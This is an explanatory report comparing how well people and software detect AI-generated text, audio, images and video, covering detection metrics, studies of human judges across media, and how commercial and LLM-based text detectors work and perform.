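# AI-generated text, audio, images and video: where detection lags behind generation

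## What does it mean for generation to outpace detection, and how is the gap measured?

Generative AI systems produce text, audio, images and video, and much of this output passes for human writing or for real photographs and recordings. Detection is the attempt to tell the two apart after the fact. People do this by reading, looking and listening, while software computes a score. Researchers mostly study the four media separately, with different test collections and reporting habits, so they need to decide what to measure before they can compare how far detection trails generation in each medium.

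In this report, a generator is an AI model that produces text, audio, images or video. A detector is software that scores how likely an item is to be AI-generated, and a human judge is a person who does the same task. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that depicts a person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. "Fake" means any AI-generated item, even if no one intends it to deceive.

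The gap between generation and detection depends on two things. The first is the money, time, skill and source material, such as a recording of the victim, needed to make a convincing fake. The second is how reliably someone can recognise the fake, and how much time and money that takes. Suppose that a forged video fools every viewer but takes a studio a month to make, while a voice clone fools most listeners and takes a minute. The gap is arguably wider for the voice clone, although the video is the better fake. The time needed for detection matters too, since a reliable test that takes a forensic examiner a day is of little use to a bank that answers thousands of calls an hour. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities judge deepfakes, similarly states that tools have become cheaper and easier to use, that detectors generalise poorly beyond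 their training data, and that viewers bear the burden of recognising fakes.

### How generators produce their output

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A speech synthesiser typically turns written text into a description of the sound's pitch, timing and timbre, and then into a waveform. To clone a voice, it also uses a sample of the target speaker. Many older image generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images, a second tries to tell them from photographs, and each trains against the other. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as the later basis for high-quality synthesis and editing. These models start from random noise and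 remove it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Diffusion video models do the same for many frames together, so that objects and movement stay consistent over time. Some of these steps leave traces. Early image detectors, for example, looked for regularities that arise when a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size.

### Three settings for detection

An unaided person can judge only from the item itself, general knowledge and any suspicion the situation arouses. A detector that analyses only the file can pick up statistical traces that people would not notice, but it too has no access to the item's history. Other software can check a mark left by the generator, either a watermark (a hidden signal in the output that a matching tool can recognise) or a provenance record (signed information about where a file came from and how it was edited).

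Official taxonomies divide detection in nearly the same way. The US standards agency NIST separates provenance-data detection, automated content-based detection and human-assisted detection. Human-assisted detection covers any method that involves a person, not just unaided viewing, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reserves the term "AI detection tools" for software that looks for generated media in general, and excludes software that looks for one particular embedded signal.

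The distinction matters because detection from the content alone has a ceiling that no engineering can raise. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the argument for text. Treat human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts, let each source be equally likely in advance, and give the detector perfect knowledge of both. It will still make mistakes on any text that both sources could have produced. Its smallest possible average error is

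error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. If TV were 0.8, the best conceivable detector would be wrong about 10% of the time. The formula is standard decision theory and applies just as well to pixels or sound. A better detector can approach the ceiling, and only a change in the evidence can move it. A watermark makes such a change by shifting the generator's distribution away from the human one, while a provenance record gives the checker something besides the content. A missing mark settles little, since, as Jia and colleagues point out, people can run a generator without its marking component.

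### Hit rates, false positives and thresholds

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as AI-generated. Suppose a test contains 100 fake images and 100 genuine photographs, and 80 of the fakes and 10 of the photographs score above the threshold. The hit rate, the share of fakes correctly called fake, is 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of genuine items wrongly called fake, is 10%. Lowering the threshold can increase either rate but cannot reduce them, and raising it has the opposite effect.

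For this reason a hit rate means nothing without the false-positive rate beside it. Readers often take "caught 50% of the fakes" to mean coin-tossing, and this is true only if the detector also flags 50% of the genuine items. On a test with equal halves,

share correct = ½ + (H − F) / 2

where H is the hit rate and F the false-positive rate. Take 100 fakes and 100 genuine items again. A detector that flags 50 of each is right about 50 fakes and 50 genuine items, or 100 out of 200, which is chance. A detector that flags 50 fakes and only 5 genuine items is right 145 times out of 200, or 72.5%. One that flags 50 fakes and 70 genuine items is right 40% of the time, and its users would do better to reverse its answers. Chance performance can also come with a hit rate well away from 50%. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with exceptional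 face-recognition ability caught 41% of synthetic faces, and once false alarms entered the calculation their ability to separate fake from real was close to nil.

One way to compare detectors fairly is to fix the false-positive rate and then see how many fakes each one catches. Jabarian and Imas (2025) do this with a "policy cap" in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The decision-maker sets the largest tolerable share of genuine texts falsely flagged as AI-generated, for instance 0.5%, and then checks which detectors stay under the cap without losing accuracy.

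Other measures don't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Suppose three fake recordings score 90, 70 and 40, and three genuine ones score 60, 35 and 25. The fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a fake with a genuine recording (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Random guessing would give 50%. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.

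Research on synthetic speech usually reports the equal error rate as its main figure. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags. A lower rate is better, and 50% is chance. With a threshold of 50, the detector in the example misses one fake out of three (the 40) and flags one genuine recording out of three (the 60), so its equal error rate is 33%. In real test sets the two rates may never match exactly, and *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) averages them at the threshold where they are closest. The same six scores produce both the 89% and the 33%, so a reader who sees only one figure could judge the detector very differently from a reader who sees only the other.

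*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) notes that the AUROC and the equal error rate depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector is used on recordings from a different telephone network and every score drops by 25 points. The order stays the same, so neither measure changes. But a user who has kept the threshold at 50 now catches only one fake out of three, where the detector used to catch two. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) tests speech detectors for this by fixing the threshold on one data set and applying it to another. The equal error rate cannot reveal the failure because the tester sets its threshold using the correct answers, which nobody has in actual use.

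*ASVspoof 5* (2024), a public challenge in detecting synthetic speech, replaced the equal error rate as the main measure in one track with a cost function that weights the two kinds of error. It reports this measure both at the best threshold in hindsight and at one fixed beforehand, but the official ranking still uses the hindsight version.

### Sensitivity and bias in human judges

Human judges usually answer "real" or "fake" and give no score, and they differ in how ready they are to say "fake". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, separates this readiness from the ability to tell the items apart. It assumes that each item produces some inner impression of fakeness and that the judge answers "fake" when the impression exceeds a personal criterion. The measure of ability is d-prime:

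d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d-prime of zero means performance at chance. The matching measure of response bias is c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), which is zero for a judge who favours neither answer.

Two invented judges, Anna and Ben, are equally good at telling fakes from genuine items but differ in bias. Anna calls 84% of fakes and 50% of genuine items fake, while Ben calls 50% of fakes and 16% of genuine items fake. Anna's hit rate is much higher, but both have a d-prime of about 1. Her c is −0.5, a lean towards "fake", and his is +0.5, a lean towards "real". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, stress that plain accuracy also mixes sensitivity and bias. Anna and Ben both get 67% right on a balanced test, but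 a third judge with the same d-prime and a very strong lean towards "real" (a c of 2) would get only 53%. A reader might wrongly conclude that this judge could barely tell fakes from genuine items.

Truth-default theory predicts this kind of bias, since it holds that people assume information is authentic until something triggers suspicion. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to frame its experiment. It counts the human item as the signal, so a "hit" is a real face called real. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) counts the AI as the signal, as this section does. The choice of signal doesn't affect d-prime but reverses the sign of c, so readers need to check it before comparing papers. Negative values in the first paper mean a lean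 towards "real". The second paper also applies a common correction for judges with perfect scores, for whom z would be infinite. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

If impressions of fake and genuine items both follow normal curves of equal spread, d-prime can be converted into an AUROC, which lets people and software be compared on one scale. A d-prime of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 76%. The assumption of equal spread is often doubtful, though, and can't be checked using simple "real or fake" answers. When it fails, d-prime varies with bias.

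### Base rates and false alarms

All these measures describe a detector's behaviour when the tester already knows what each item is. A teacher, moderator or bank clerk has the opposite problem: the detector has raised an alarm, and the question is whether the item is really fake. The share of alarms that are correct is the precision, and it depends on how common fakes are:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

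Here π is the base rate, the proportion of fakes among the items the detector checks. In Schnell's example, a detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 (1%) are AI-generated. It flags 95 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 essays that people wrote. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, a precision of 16%. If half of the essays were AI-generated, its precision would be 95%. With these error rates, false alarms outnumber correct ones whenever fakes make up less than 5% of the total.

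At low base rates, the false-positive rate matters much more than the hit rate. If the detector in this example caught every AI essay, its precision would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it kept its 95% hit rate but cut its false-positive rate to 1%, its precision would be 49%. This effect can reverse the ranking of real detectors. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of image detectors had a precision of 13% at a base rate of 1%, compared with 57% for one rival detector, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

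The AUROC does not reflect any of this because it does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, and bases the acceptable precision on the consequences of acting on an alarm. Calling a customer back before a large transfer costs little compared with the possible loss, so a bank can tolerate many false alarms. Blocking routine calls on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. Checking only high-value transfers may also raise the proportion of fakes among the items checked, and therefore the precision.

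### Why scores from different media are hard to compare

Even on the same measure, scores of 90% for text and 90% for video may not be comparable, because the test sets differ in both their genuine items and their fakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detectors with thresholds set for 1% false positives on benchmark text flagged more than 1% of ordinary web pages, apparently in part because site templates triggered them, although the counting method also overstates the rate somewhat. The proportion of fakes also affects accuracy. The test set of *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake-image detectors, is 79% fake, so a program that always answers "fake" gets 79% right, and some of the detectors labeled nearly every image fake. Researchers also disagree about what counts as fake. An essay that a student wrote and a language model corrected could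 be classed either way, and so could a photograph with one altered corner. Even within a single medium, results vary, with human accuracy ranging from 58% to 89% across the studies of video deepfakes reviewed in *Is this real?*

The generators used in tests also differ in age. Detectors usually do worse on output from generators that were absent from their training data, a drop known as generator shift, and a test that uses only familiar or outdated generators won't show this drop. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target for human judges too. Ivory and colleagues note that image generators came out earlier than voice generators, and that research on synthetic faces is therefore further along. A comparison of published results can easily match old GAN faces with recent voice clones, so that the difference reflects the age of the generators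 as much as the medium.

The last difficulty is that items differ in how much evidence they contain. A text may be a two-line review or a whole thesis, a voice clip may last three seconds or ten minutes, and a video contains many images and often a soundtrack. An ideal detector can only gain from more evidence, as Schnell shows for longer texts, but real detectors and tired people may not benefit. Jabarian and Imas therefore look separately at passages of 50 words or fewer. There is no agreed way to compare amounts of evidence across media. Ivory and colleagues showed each face for 2.75 seconds, the average length of their voice clips. This equalises the time but perhaps not the evidence, because a viewer can take in a whole face at once, while a listener has to wait for the sentence to finish.

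## Are people better at recognising fakes in some media than in others?

The largest review of this question found differences between media, but the evidence for them is weak. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for audio (95% confidence interval 38% to 83%), 57% for video (48% to 67%), 53% for images (42% to 65%) and 52% for text (37% to 66%). All four intervals overlap one another and include 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The audio average also rests on only eight results, compared with 26 for video. The review therefore can't show that people do better than guessing in any medium, let alone that they recognise fake audio better than fake text.

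It is also unclear what these percentages measure. The abstract calls them "accuracy", which normally covers both genuine and fake items, but it also uses the term "detection rates (sensitivity)", which normally means the share of fakes correctly identified. The two measures can differ a lot if judges usually answer "real".

The review's second measure, an odds ratio of 0.64, points to such a difference. Odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. If the comparison is with a guesser, whose odds are 1, then participants gave 0.64 correct answers for each wrong one, which means 39% of their answers were correct (0.64/1.64). The preprint, *As good as chance*, interprets this as a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which is worse than guessing. On this measure audio scores 45%, text and video 40% each, and images 35%, so text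 is no longer last. The 39% and the overall accuracy of 56% would be consistent if the 39% covered only fakes and the 56% covered equal numbers of fakes and genuine items. Participants would then have recognised about 72% of the genuine items. This is conjecture, because the two figures pool different numbers of results.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and found that people were best at recognising AI-generated voices, then images, then text. He judged the studies too different to pool, so he counted the results with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. These were all three results for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

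This count puts text at a disadvantage because Ramos calculated each interval from the number of judges, regardless of how many items each judge saw, and seven of the text studies had eight judges or fewer. In one, two poetry critics both identified the AI-generated poem, but an interval based on two people runs from about 34% to 100%, so the result doesn't count as above chance. In another, two admissions raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and that result doesn't count as above chance either. The voice studies had 36, 50 and 294 listeners. People can also score above chance and still perform poorly. In the largest voice study, Barrington and colleagues concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to identify voice clones.

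### Comparisons within one experiment

Reviews compare results from different people who judged different items under different instructions. Ivory and colleagues removed one of these differences by having the same 172 people, all aged 18 to 30, each judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them AI-generated. Participants did better on faces than on voices, the reverse of the order in both reviews. They classified 65.5% of the faces correctly but only 54.0% of the voices, with average d-primes (a measure of sensitivity, where 0 is chance) of 0.85 and 0.20. About 13% of participants scored at or below chance on faces, and 35% did on voices.

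People who did well with faces were barely more likely to do well with voices. The correlation was about 0.15 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Ivory and colleagues suggest that the skill may be specific to each medium, and that courts should not assume an expert on fake images can also judge recordings. But even a substantial shared skill might produce a low correlation here, because most of the variation in voice scores could be noise. Each person heard only 20 real and 20 cloned voices, and by a rough calculation luck alone would give equally able listeners d-primes with a standard deviation of about 0.4, close to the observed 0.45.

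Participants were about equally confident in the two tasks, but their confidence indicated whether they were right only for faces. Ivory and colleagues measured this with a version of the AUROC that shows how well confidence separates a judge's correct answers from the wrong ones, where 50% means it doesn't separate them at all. The score was 59% for faces and 48% for voices. Average confidence was still slightly higher after correct voice judgments than after wrong ones (3.83 against 3.74 on a five-point scale), so the two analyses don't quite agree, but in both, confident listeners were hardly more likely to be right.

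In 2022, Frank, Herbert and colleagues surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China for *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), giving each person audio, images or news articles. They expected images to be the most convincing fakes and text the least. Fake audio was the least convincing instead, but average accuracy was close to 50% almost everywhere.

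In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) asked 1,276 North Americans to judge whether images and short clips were real, at the speed they would browse a news feed. Overall accuracy was 51.2%. Accuracy was lowest for images and highest for clips that combined video with sound, but the difference was only five percentage points.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants. The first used 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and presented each at random as a transcript, a recording, a silent video or a video with sound. Because the speech stayed the same while the medium changed, this design isolates the effect of the medium better than the others. However, the transcript condition is an unusual test of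 text, because readers had to decide whether a politician had said the words, and a person could have written the false ones.

| Average accuracy (%) | Text | Audio | Still image | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues, range over three countries | 51.5–54.5 | 50.6–59.2 | 45.9–49.9 | – | – |
| Ivory and colleagues | – | 54.0 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Cooke and colleagues | – | 53.7 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 54.5 |
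| Groh and colleagues, first experiment | 57 | 81 | – | 64 (no subtitles) | 86 (no subtitles) |

Accuracy for audio varies by 30 percentage points across these experiments, from 51% to 81%, which is about as large as the biggest gap between two media within any one experiment. People were less accurate with still images than with audio in two experiments, but much more accurate with images in a third. The most consistent result is that people judge videos more accurately when the sound is included.

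### Why sound can make video easier to judge

Cooke and colleagues showed 30 clips to two groups of participants, with sound to one and muted to the other. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. The answer format may explain part of this difference, since participants chose among four answers for clips with sound (everything authentic, only the picture fake, only the sound fake, or both fake) and between two for muted clips. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, sound raised accuracy from 64% to 86%.

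One explanation is that every added channel is another place where a generator can make a mistake. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in the picture and, independently, a 20% chance of noticing one in the voice. The chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%.

Video with sound gives the viewer two chances to spot a flaw, but also two chances to mistake an innocent oddity for one. Adding sound to the picture therefore improves accuracy only if real flaws are more noticeable than innocent oddities. A combined fake can also have flaws that neither the sound nor the picture reveals alone, such as lips that don't match the words.

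Mismatches of this kind matter outside video too. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed news items, phishing messages and social media posts to 785 people, mostly from the United States, India and Singapore. D-prime was 2.83 for social media posts that combined text with visuals and 0.87 for text-only posts, equivalent to 92% and 67% correct for an unbiased judge. Participants' most common reason for calling a combined post AI-generated was that its text and visuals didn't match in content or sentiment. The paper describes the overall result as only slightly better than guessing, but its average d-prime of 1.64 would mean about 79% correct for an unbiased judge. The ranking of the two kinds of post is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

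Authentic footage or sound can also make an accompanying fake harder to recognise. In their fourth experiment, Groh and colleagues took real speeches and replaced some of the presidents' voices with those of actors. Participants recognised the actors in about 85% of cases from sound alone, but in only about 75% when they also saw the authentic footage. In Cooke and colleagues' study, participants correctly judged about 49% of clips in which both picture and sound were fake, but about 43% of those in which a fake picture came with authentic sound. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), at least one listener reported that a video playing alongside a voice clip made the voice more believable.

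Listening to the voice also seems to help more with genuine videos than with fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people who relied on vocal cues such as tone correctly identified about 81% of real videos and 69% of deepfakes. Those who relied on visual cues such as facial irregularities correctly identified about 78% of real videos and 84% of deepfakes. People chose their own cues, so the cues may not have caused the difference.

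An earlier review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), covered 40 studies available by December 2023 and found mixed evidence on video and audio. In one study of deepfakes made by inexperienced creators, participants thought about a third of the voices vaguely resembled the target when heard alone, but no clip was realistic enough to convince them once the picture was added. Another study found no significant difference between video and audio deepfakes in how accurate people thought they were.

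It is uncertain whether sound still helps people recognise fakes made with recent generators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI output that combines media still seems easier to recognise than AI-written text or synthetic audio alone. But Cooke and colleagues used only tools from before 2024, and Groh and colleagues altered the lips in existing footage to match a separately produced voice. Newer systems such as Veo 3 can generate picture and sound together, which may remove many of the mismatches. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people classified 60% of clips correctly when the fakes came from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. That is a modest score for people who knew that fakes were present, but the study didn't test the same clips without sound, so it can't show how much sound helped.

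### Generators, voices and faces in the test

The choice of generator can decide where a medium ranks. All the face experiments in the table took their real faces from the same collection of photographs, so they differed mainly in the fakes. Accuracy was below 50% when Frank and colleagues and Cooke and colleagues used faces from GANs, but 65.5% when Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The newer fakes were easier to recognise, perhaps because participants found them more distinctive than real faces, whereas earlier research had found GAN faces more average than real ones. Ivory and colleagues' participants had also seen eight labelled examples and practised with feedback, which may explain part of the difference. In another image study in the review by Ramos, people identified 64% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev.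 Images would probably have ranked last if the study had used only that model.

Accuracy on audio depends just as much on the test material. In Frank and colleagues' study, it was 59% for German, 51% for English and 52% for Chinese. The German fakes sounded more robotic and noisy, and without them audio no longer scores higher than text. Groh and colleagues tested the effect directly by giving the same 16 fabricated videos two different soundtracks. Participants recognised 83% of the fakes when an actor imitated the president and 72% when a text-to-speech system did. In a later experiment that used only text-to-speech fakes, hearing a speech instead of reading it raised accuracy by 15 points for fabricated speeches and 4 points for real ones, or about 10 points on an even mixture. The gain had been 24 points in the first experiment, which used actors. Other conditions also changed, and only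 the first experiment gave feedback, but much of the high score for audio in the table probably reflects actors' imperfect imitations.

Participants in the political experiments also had the advantage of knowing the speakers. Somoray and colleagues found that familiarity with the person shown improves detection. A listener who knows how Biden speaks can compare a recording with memory, but this was impossible with the unknown speakers in Ivory and colleagues' study. Knowing the language helps a little too. In Cooke and colleagues' study, accuracy was about three points higher for audio in a language the listener spoke fluently, and four to five points higher for video with sound. Even so, a familiar voice isn't safe to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

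### Warnings and the bias towards "real"

In nearly all these experiments, researchers tell participants that some items are fake, a warning people seldom get outside a laboratory. In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues instead asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the fabricated videos with sound (against 6% of the genuine ones), 13% of the fabricated recordings (against 9%) and 7% of the fabricated transcripts (against 5%). An earlier group, asked directly whether the same fabricated videos were fake, recognised 72% of them. Some people may have had doubts that they didn't write down, so the effect of asking directly could be smaller than this gap suggests.

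The ranking may also change when people aren't asked whether something is fake. Without that question, silent videos raised the rate of justified suspicion by 10 points over transcripts, and recordings raised it by 6. People who had to give a verdict did better with recordings than with silent videos. The intervals around the two increases overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance. If it is real, people who aren't looking for fakes are more likely to notice a strange face than a strange voice.

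Warnings seem to matter for text as well. One study in the review by Ramos had 21 women chat with either a person or an AI. Accuracy was 52% for those without a warning and 85% for those who knew that their partner might be an AI. The sample is tiny, but the 33-point difference is far larger than the ten-point difference between the media with the highest and lowest accuracy in Diel and colleagues. Somoray and colleagues report detection rates from 0% to 83.5% in studies that asked about fakes only indirectly.

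People tend to answer "real" even when warned. In a study by Cooke and colleagues, participants correctly classified 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. Frank and colleagues found that participants rated between 55% and 79% of fakes as human-made, depending on country and medium. In the United States and Germany, they rated fake faces as human-made more often than real ones. A higher share of fakes doesn't necessarily make people more suspicious. Groh and colleagues showed some participants a set of speeches in which 80% were fabricated and others a set in which 20% were, without telling them the proportion. Those who saw mostly fakes were slightly more inclined to call a speech real.

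The strength of this bias differs between media, which can distort a ranking. Ivory and colleagues found a stronger bias towards "real" for faces (c = −0.24) than for voices (c = −0.07), with negative values meaning "real". Their results imply that participants recognised 74% of real faces and 57% of synthetic ones, compared with 56% of real voices and 51% of cloned ones. Participants were thus 17 points more accurate on faces than on voices when the items were genuine, but only 6 points more accurate when they were fake. For someone who mainly needs to catch fakes, the two media were much closer than the overall accuracies of 65.5% and 54.0% suggest. A review that mixes hit rates with overall accuracy could change the apparent gap between media by similar amounts, so the unclear wording in Diel and colleagues matters.

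### Training and feedback

People detect fakes better on average with training or other help, though the gains vary by medium. Diel and colleagues pooled 15 results and found an accuracy of 65%, with an interval of 55% to 74%, entirely above chance. The improvement was clearest for video. Besides training, the 65% figure covers help from AI detectors and "caricaturization", which exaggerates the flaws in a fake so that viewers notice them. People who have used these two aids may be no better at detection without them.

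Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62% accuracy for still faces in experiments designed to improve detection, but they caution against reading much practical value into the result. Training people to detect fake voices has proved harder. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on synthetic speech, participants who first heard examples of fakes had an AUROC of 76%, only slightly above the 74% for those who had not. Averaging many listeners' answers helped far more, giving an AUROC of about 95% whether or not they had heard the examples. None of the findings Ramos lists for text concerns training.

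Feedback after each answer also has a small effect. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, where participants got immediate feedback, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per item, or about four points over 32 speeches. In two later experiments without feedback, it didn't rise measurably. But accuracy rose by 0.3 points per item when participants had to tell presidents from actors without feedback, so practice alone may account for some of the gain in the first experiment.

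Some apparent gains come only from greater suspicion. Ivory and colleagues cite training that made people more sceptical of faces but no better at telling real ones from fake. Groh and colleagues cite a video experiment with 94 participants in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 points. The test contained 25 deepfakes and four real videos, so a participant who answered "fake" every time would have scored 86%.

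## Can AI-written text be detected?

A language model can write a convincing 500-word page in seconds, probably for a few cents at most, and checking that page costs between about two and 25 cents. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, or about two cents per 500 words. The model has to process each document and write out its observations and a verdict, so writing a page with it should cost a similar amount. Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector from Pangram Labs, costs $376 for the same documents, or 25 cents per 500 words. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas put the average price of an earlier version at about two cents per passage.

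Anyone checking for AI-generated text also has to pay to check the genuine texts. Jabarian and Imas divide the price per passage by the hit rate to get the cost of a correct detection, which works only if every passage is AI-generated. If 10 out of 1,000 documents are AI-generated and Pangram catches them all, each detection costs about $38 instead of 38 cents. In the blog post *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a university teacher reports paying about $30 to check some fifty student responses per semester over seven years, and leaving the rest unchecked because of the cost. A school or publisher can probably afford such prices, but a platform with a million 100-word posts a day would pay Pangram $50,000 a day.

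### How text detectors work

One long-established approach uses a language model to measure how predictable each token is, given the tokens before it. The usual summary is the perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of them is a surprising word with a probability of 0.05, the perplexity rises to about 3.6. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 91% for perplexity alone on answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, both now old.

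Other detectors refine this use of predictability. GPTZero, a commercial product, also measures how much predictability varies over the course of a text. Binoculars compares the probabilities from two language models. DetectGPT makes small changes to the wording and checks whether the text becomes less probable. AI-written text usually does, because its original wording was already highly probable. Binoculars and DetectGPT don't need labelled examples of human and AI writing, but they can mistake predictable human writing, such as contracts and standard letters, for AI writing.

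A trained classifier learns to distinguish AI text from human text from examples of both. Pangram's developers have language models write a counterpart to each human text, which they call a synthetic mirror. The pairing makes it harder for the classifier to rely on irrelevant differences such as the subject. AI answers also tend to be longer than human ones, so Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count. The classifier can be a language model with a final layer that outputs a category instead of the next token. Version 3.1 of Pangram's detector had four categories, from "Human-Written" to "Fully AI-Generated", and Pangram tuned it to make false positives five times less likely than misses.

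This first round of training leaves too many false positives. According to Pangram, the initial data could not take the model from 99% to 99.999% accuracy because it contained too few difficult cases. The company therefore uses hard-negative mining, which *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) sets out as a loop:

1. Run the classifier on a large pool of human texts.
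2. Collect a sample of the texts that it wrongly flags.
3. Generate a synthetic mirror for each of them.
4. Add both to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat.

The developers kept about four million texts out of the training procedure to measure very low false-positive rates. The procedure also reduced false positives on emails, which they had left out of the training data.

The simplest method is to ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave each model one document and a fixed prompt, without web access or examples. They asked for a list of observations with quotations, then for the share of the prose and the share of the ideas that came from AI. They counted a share of at least 0.5 as AI. Unlike most detectors, this method produces reasons that a person can examine. The models typically cite hedged claims as signs of AI prose and explicitly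 stated morals as signs of AI ideas.

Until recently, prompting a language model to detect AI-written text worked badly. Baidya and colleagues found that prompted models lagged far behind trained classifiers, but the strongest model they tried was GPT-4o-mini. Newer models are more accurate, even without being trained as detectors. In a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o from 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026. Across 61 models, overall accuracy on prose and ideas correlated at 0.94 with an index of general capability.

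### Accuracy on fully human and fully AI-written text

The best detectors make very few mistakes when a text comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model given ordinary instructions. The table gives results from three tests, including one by the research group Epoch AI.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold of 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
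| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% |
| | Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 3% |

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and 1,992 matching AI passages from each of four models. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest miss rates among these models. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at a threshold of 0.5. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each genre, it missed at most 5% of them in any genre. These thresholds varied widely, and Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels.

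When false positives were capped at 0.5%, only Pangram stayed within the limit without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Under a cap of 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of the passages from most models. But the sample had 1,992 human passages, so a single error would have meant a false positive rate of 0.05%. Pangram could meet the stricter cap only by making no errors, and a detector with a true rate of up to about 0.15% could also do that in a sample this size. An open-source detector trained on text from the much older GPT-2 did far worse than the commercial products, flagging 95% of the human passages as AI-written at a threshold of 0.5.

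In June 2026, Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from plain prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, and another 297 in the style of particular authors. The detectors missed at most two of the plainly prompted passages. When the models imitated an author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

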